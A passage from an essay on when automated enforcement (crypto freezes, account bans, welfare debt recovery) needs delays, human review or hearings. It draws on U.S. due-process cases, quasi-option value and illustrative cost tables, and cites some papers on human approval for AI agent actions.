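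The council made that decision itself, but the safeguard it installed alongside the restriction works automatically. Arbitrum reports its results to Ethereum, and participants can challenge a false report. A program resolves the dispute by checking a single step of the computation. If the program ever accepts two contradictory answers to the same step, the checking must be faulty. The safeguard then pauses settlement, including withdrawals to Ethereum, until the council repairs the fault and restarts settlement. Arbitrum continues to process transactions in the meantime.

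### Automatic pause and automatic confiscation

Arbitrum's guard only has to detect a contradiction between answers. Software that confiscated funds would have to determine which answer is false, who is cheating and who should receive the money. The dispute over the KelpDAO ether shows how hard that last question can be, even for judges.

A false alarm also does much more harm if the software confiscates money than if it pauses the account. Suppose monitoring software raises 50 alarms a year, each over an account holding $200,000, and only five are real attacks. If it pauses the accounts and a person reviews each case within a day, 45 innocent owners wait up to a day for their money. If it confiscates the balances, those owners lose a total of $9 million and have to get it back from whoever received it.

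An attacker can abuse an automatic pause by setting off the alarm on purpose, perhaps with an agent that does so every hour. This could disrupt a whole market, but it doesn't pay the attacker directly. If the same alarm triggered a transfer, a thief could try to direct the money to an address he chose.

A pause that nobody reviews and ends can harm an owner almost as much as a confiscation. Arbitrum's guard could hold a withdrawal until the twelve-member council repairs the fault, so users still depend on how quickly the council can act.

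## When to require a delay, an appeal or human approval

American courts use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes a person before it takes something from her. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it thought he had recovered. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He disputed part of the letter, but in July the government told him that his benefits would end that month. He sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

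The Court weighed three things:

- the private interest, meaning what the person stands to lose
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how far extra procedure would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that anyone who won an appeal would get full back pay, so the loss was temporary. It considered medical reports fairly reliable, so it expected hearings to correct few mistakes. Hearings would also be expensive, partly because the government would have to keep paying people while they waited.

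In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the same Court had required a hearing before a state could stop someone's welfare payments. A recipient may have nothing to live on during an appeal. Welfare cases also often depend on whether the recipient is telling the truth, which is hard to judge from written documents.

Eldridge lost, but the Court's reasoning gives little support to a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which judged intent from a form. The agency had also given Eldridge its reasons before it stopped his benefits, whereas the people who sued over MiDAS said they received no reasons beforehand.

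The decision is weakest in its treatment of temporary loss. A recipient could wait more than a year for a ruling after a hearing, and back pay would not return a house lost in the meantime. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

The constitutional rule applies only to governments, so it doesn't entitle someone to a hearing when Meta bans them or Tether blocks them. But a private company can ask the same three questions when it designs a penalty.

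### Property that can disappear

In 1985 police in Hawaii found drugs in James Good's home, and he pleaded guilty. Four and a half years later, the federal government seized the house without warning him, after a magistrate had heard only the government's side. The government also took the $900 a month that Good was earning in rent. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Mathews test and ruled that he should have had notice and a hearing first. A house can't be moved or hidden, and the government could have prevented a sale by filing a public notice of the lawsuit. If it had evidence that an owner would destroy a house, it could have asked for a restraining order.

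A U.S. state may seize a car immediately if someone could otherwise remove or hide it, provided that a timely hearing follows. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), which concerned two women who had lent their cars to people whom Alabama police then arrested for drug offences. The women wanted an earlier hearing on whether the police could keep the cars until the timely hearing, but the Court held that the Constitution does not require one.

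Stolen ether can be moved out of reach much faster than a car, which justifies freezing it first and hearing the owner afterwards. Collecting a welfare debt is less urgent, like seizing a house, which can't be moved. Under Robodebt, Centrelink was claiming back money it had already paid out, so waiting another month for payslips would have done it little harm.

A social media account falls somewhere between the two. It can't disappear, because the company holds the data, but its owner can keep defrauding people. That may justify suspending the account at once, but it gives the company no reason to hurry the deletion.

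### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists worked out when it is better to delay a permanent decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, introduced what economists now call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would be worth but does not yet know the value of the forest, which may contain useful genetic information. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it can still clear the forest later and may know more by then. Quasi-option value is how much better waiting is than the better of the two immediate choices, clearing the forest or preserving it for ever.

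Suppose a platform is 98% sure that an account belongs to a scammer. Deleting a scammer's account is worth $200, and deleting an innocent person's account does $5,000 of harm. Deleting the account now is worth $96 on average (0.98 × $200 − 0.02 × $5,000), which is better than never deleting it. But suppose the platform can freeze the account for a week, at a cost of $300 if the owner is innocent, and then learn the truth. It will delete the account only if the owner is a scammer, so the average gain rises to $190 (0.98 × $200 − 0.02 × $300). The $94 difference is the quasi-option value.

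If the platform learns nothing during that week, it will delete the account anyway, and the freeze will only have reduced its gain from $96 to $90. A 30-day delay before deletion is therefore worth little if the owner gets no notice and no employee looks at the case.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where postponing action avoids spending money that nobody can recover but lets the damage grow. A bank that waits to find out whether a payment is a theft may lose the money. Freezing the payment lets the bank complete it or return the money later. If the bank can't freeze the payment, it has to compare two losses that may both be permanent.

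*Metis AI* (2026) argues that ordinary expected-value reasoning is biased towards irreversible action because it treats a decision as a single calculation. That criticism is fair when the only options are deleting the account now and never deleting it. But adding waiting as a third option fixed the problem, and waiting then had the highest expected value.

### The cost of five procedures

A platform can compare whole procedures in the same way. Suppose its software flags 100,000 accounts and 2% of the flags, or 2,000, are wrong. The other inputs are also invented:

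- A permanent penalty does $5,000 of harm to an innocent person.
- A temporary hold does $300 of harm to an innocent person.
- A human review costs $10 and catches 60% of the errors.
- Each real violator who stays active during the review does $20 of harm.
- Appeals cost $50,000 in total and correct half of the errors that remain.

| Procedure | Cost of the procedure and the wait | Permanent errors | Total |
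|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate permanent action | None | 2,000 × $5,000 = $10m | $10m |
| Approval before any action | Reviews $1m + active violators $1.96m | 800 × $5,000 = $4m | $6.96m |
| Hold, then appeal | Holds $0.6m + appeals $0.05m | 1,000 × $5,000 = $5m | $5.65m |
| Hold, then review before the penalty becomes permanent | Holds $0.6m + reviews $1m | 800 × $5,000 = $4m | $5.6m |
| Hold, review and appeal | Holds $0.6m + reviews $1m + appeals $0.05m | 400 × $5,000 = $2m | $3.65m |

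The best procedure costs little more than a third as much as immediate permanent action, but it still leaves 400 innocent people with a permanent penalty. Some of the inputs are hard to measure, as they are in Elem and Talmon's formula for blockchain overrides, so the points at which the ranking of procedures changes are more useful than the total costs.

Holding accounts before review costs $0.6 million here, while leaving violators active costs $1.96 million, so holding is better unless more than 6.25% of the flags are wrong. If half of them are wrong, as in the earlier example of a platform with a billion accounts, the holds cost $15 million and the active violators only $1 million. A platform with such an inaccurate detector should usually have a person review each case before freezing the account, unless the suspected offence does far more than $20 of harm.

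Adding human review to a hold and an appeal costs $1 million and prevents 600 permanent errors, so it is worth paying for if each error does more than about $1,667 of harm. If each error does $5,000 of harm, reviewers must catch at least 20% of the mistakes to justify their cost. That may be too much to expect when they have 14.4 seconds for each case.

The table leaves out the harm done by violators whom reviewers release by mistake. If reviewers released 5% of the 98,000 violators, or 4,900, and each did about $408 of further harm, that harm would cancel out the $2 million that review saves. Spammers might well do less harm than that, but thieves with access to other people's wallets could do much more.

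A company could also easily get the 2% error rate wrong. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes that a bank let its fraud-scoring software approve low-scoring transactions, or block high-scoring ones, only if recent random audits of similar transactions show few enough mistakes. Analysts would decide the rest.

Deng tested this on three sets of financial data, using simulated audits. The software could decide between 67% and 84% of the cases, and analysts had to look at between 24% and 46%. The shares overlap because analysts also audit some of the software's decisions. These results assume that the error rate did not change as the audits aged, and Deng proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption of this kind. The assumption may fail if fraudsters have changed their methods since the bank last learned which of its decisions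 were wrong.

### Small penalties

Now suppose the penalty is hiding a comment, with no separate hold, and a permanent mistake does only $50 of harm. Immediate action costs $100,000 (2,000 mistakes at $50 each). Reviewing all 100,000 flags costs $1 million, ten times as much, even if the reviewers catch every mistake.

For small penalties, such as hiding a comment, an appeal alone is usually enough. An appeals process that cost $50,000 and corrected 1,000 mistakes worth $50 each would only break even, but few people would bother to appeal over a hidden comment, so the process would probably cost less. Appeals also help the company find faults in its software, a benefit that lasts beyond one batch of comments.

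Small penalties become large when a company adds them together. If five hidden comments can lead a company to delete someone's account, a person should check all five first.

### Matching the procedure to the penalty

These sums suggest that software should act alone if serious harm will happen before anyone can review the case, but only in a way that people can undo. They also suggest that a person should approve any serious loss before it becomes permanent, and that small penalties need only an appeal.

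| Situation | What software may do alone | What needs a person's approval | What the affected person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen money is moving | Freeze it | Giving it to anyone | A hearing soon after the freeze |
| An account seems to be defrauding other users | Suspend it | Deleting it | An appeal while the company keeps the data |
| An agency suspects an old overpayment | Ask for evidence | Claiming the debt | A chance to answer first, and an appeal |
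| A comment seems to break a minor rule | Hide it | Nothing | An appeal |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes a similar rule for AI systems that build and defend software. It uses five criteria: how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone can undo it, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can manipulate the inputs. It treats reversibility as the most important because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". It also notes that nobody can approve each action if a competent review takes longer than the time available.

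*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent may perform a type of action on its own after enough consecutive approvals. An agent with a 2% error rate would get 149 actions right in a row only about 5% of the time. One rejection restarts the count, so reaching such a run takes about 965 approvals on average. The system never lifts the approval requirement for actions that nobody can undo, on the grounds that a clean record doesn't make them recoverable.

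That exclusion is stricter than the cost comparison requires. If a review costs $10 and catches 60% of wrong flags, reviewing a $5,000 penalty stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one in 300 flags is wrong. A company could show that its error rate is this low with roughly 900 correct decisions in a row, if someone had established the right answer in each case. Approvals alone would be poor evidence, because automation bias leads reviewers to approve mistakes. The stricter rule is easier to defend for penalties that could ruin someone.

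### Timelocks, quarantine and staged penalties

A timelock is a compulsory delay in a smart contract between a decision and its execution. In *An Architecture for Decentralised Deployment and Operation of Blockchain Applications* (2026), a new version of the software has to wait after a vote so that users can prepare. *Towards a Formal Foundation for Blockchain Rollups* (2024) describes how users of a rollup, a network like Arbitrum that records its results on another blockchain, can also leave during the delay. If the operators announce an upgrade that would block certain addresses, the owners of those addresses can force their withdrawals before the upgrade takes effect.

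A timelock gives honest users time to leave before a hostile change takes effect, but a thief could use that time to leave too. Timelocks therefore suit rule changes and payouts of frozen assets, but not the freeze itself. Arbitrum's council can take stolen ether at once, but releasing it requires a vote and then a delay. Such a delay protects against a bad decision only if someone is watching and can cancel it, or if users can withdraw their money first.

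Quarantine keeps an account or asset out of use without destroying it or giving it to someone else. A platform can hide a profile but keep the photographs, and a welfare agency can record a debt as disputed without collecting it. The public notice the Supreme Court suggested in Good's case would have worked similarly, by discouraging a sale while he kept collecting rent. A quarantine should block only what it needs to. A suspended florist could still download her customers' addresses, and a bank could let the owner of a frozen account pay her rent.

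A quarantine also needs a deadline, because its harm grows with time. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents in companies, uses the permanent blocking of a bank account as an example of an action that could wait for human approval. If nobody answers in time, the request ends or stays on hold, so the agent never gets permission by default. But if the account is already frozen, keeping the request on hold prolongs the freeze. The bank could avoid this by ending the freeze at the deadline unless an employee renews it and gives a reason.

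Staged penalties start mild and become harsher only if the problem continues. Molina-Jimenez and Felizia, in *On the use of smart hybrid contracts to provide flexibility*, describe a contract that reminds a debtor before the deadline and collects the money automatically if he misses it. It can collect only if he has set money aside or the contract has access to an account. A reminder takes almost no effort to send and gives someone who has already paid a chance to object.

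Software that treats silence as an admission, as MiDAS did, can take someone through every stage of enforcement without her knowing that the first has begun. Before a penalty becomes severe, the agency should therefore have evidence that its message arrived, or try another way to reach her.

### Contracts that stop for human judgment

Molina-Jimenez and Felizia also propose hybrid contracts, in which code handles ordinary cases and pauses for a human decision in others. One person may decide, or a committee in borderline cases. In their most serious example, a contract that enforces prison sentences would pause so that people could consider whether a sentence was fair. They would limit many other contracts to monitoring. Such a contract might record a late payment and leave people to decide how to respond.

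It is difficult to get the program to recognise a borderline case. Molina-Jimenez and Felizia assume that a contract stops when it reaches a gap its designers left, whether deliberately or by accident. Designers can easily write a deliberate gap, for example by sending every claim above $10,000 to a committee. But a program with an accidental gap often keeps running, as The DAO's did. Robodebt's averages also looked like any other income figures, so they didn't stand out as borderline.

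The conditions for stopping should therefore be ones the program can check, such as a large loss, a missing payslip or an unanswered letter. The DAO's program could have stopped whenever a member tried to withdraw more than her recorded share. That rule would have caught the attack even if nobody had foreseen reentrancy, as long as the program kept a correct total of each member's withdrawals.

### Objections to delay and discretion

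Delay helps offenders if they remain free to act. In the example, the 98,000 violators do $1.96 million of harm when the platform waits for approval, and none when it holds their accounts first. Under American tax law, the government must normally give a taxpayer notice and a chance for a hearing before it takes her property to pay a tax bill, but it can act sooner if delay would jeopardise collection, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in Good's case. An agency that wants to penalise someone before hearing from her should have to show that delay would create a similar risk in her case.

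Another objection is that a power to make exceptions invites favouritism and pressure. Meta restored some accounts only after journalists called, and several prominent people at the Ethereum Foundation had a stake in The DAO. Putting each exception to a vote may not help much. Token holders can often delegate their votes, and across 52 blockchain organisations in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of the delegated voting power, and the ten largest held about 98%. That doesn't show the delegates conspire, but anyone who wants to sway a vote may need to pressure only a few people.

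Fixed rules do not remove favouritism either, because the people who write them can favour themselves. Limiting the discretion is more practical. Elem and Talmon borrow several limits from constitutional law: emergency action should be a last resort, have an explicit legal basis, be proportionate, and aim only at ending the emergency. The decision-maker should also not profit from the penalty. The Supreme Court thought a hearing was especially important in Good's case because the government stood to gain from taking the house. Michigan also stood to gain from its fraud penalties.

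It also matters whether a reviewer can impose penalties or only cancel them. A reviewer who can only cancel penalties might let off a friend, but she can't use that power to ruin an enemy.

Reviewers also differ, so whether an innocent person is penalized may depend on who reads her file. A second reviewer can help. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 60% of the errors, and either can cancel a penalty. Two reviewers would miss 320 of the 2,000 errors, compared with 800 for one. The second review would cost about $1 million and, after appeals, save $1.2 million. This gain is small and depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If both see only a quarterly average, as some of Michigan's investigators probably did, the second review adds nothing. A second reviewer could also cancel a violator's penalty by mistake.

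Lastly, an average can hide grave harm to a few people. In the cost comparison, a permanent error does $5,000 of harm on average. The average would be about the same if ten of the 2,000 innocent people lost $500,000 each and the others lost about $2,500. The ten might include a florist whose business closes. The Mathews test has the same weakness, because the Court said procedure should reflect the risk of error in most cases, not "the rare exceptions".

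Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, criticises the test for concentrating on technique at the expense of values. A court can estimate how many errors a hearing would prevent, but it can't work out from that number what a person deserves before losing her home. *Metis AI* goes further and rejects optimisation when the harm from an error is unbounded and irrecoverable. Few of the penalties discussed here could do unbounded harm, but the objection is strong enough to justify a minimum level of procedure that should be kept however much other people would save by reducing it.

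### When a hearing should be a right

Some losses are so serious that a person should get a hearing whatever the cost comparison shows:

- the money she needs for food or housing
- her home, or most of her savings
- the account or licence on which her living depends
- an official finding of fraud or another serious offence

The hearing should come before the loss begins, unless delay would let the property disappear or put other people in danger. In those cases an immediate hold is reasonable if a hearing follows soon afterwards and before the loss becomes permanent. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in Mathews v. Eldridge that it had consistently required some form of hearing before a person is finally deprived of property.

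*Goldberg* sets out what a full hearing contains. The person gets timely notice with detailed reasons, and she can bring a lawyer, present her case orally and question the witnesses against her. An impartial official decides based on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and explains the decision. A platform may not need all of this for a disputed account, and a video call might be enough. But the official must be able to cancel the penalty, and the person must see the evidence in time to answer it.

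There are two reasons not to leave this decision to a cost comparison. First, the organisation that wants to save money usually supplies the figures, and it can make hearings look wasteful by underestimating its error rate or the harm its mistakes do. Second, a person who is about to lose her home has a claim to an explanation and a chance to reply, even if the hearing is unlikely to change the result. Nobody can reliably identify the innocent people without hearing them, even if most people who use this right are guilty.

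A right to a hearing need not be very expensive. If 1% of the 100,000 flags in the example threatened a loss this serious and each hearing cost $500, the hearings would add $0.5 million. Preventing just one of the ten $500,000 losses would cover that cost. The U.S. Constitution requires only the government to hold such hearings, so legislators would have to create a similar right against platforms and token issuers.
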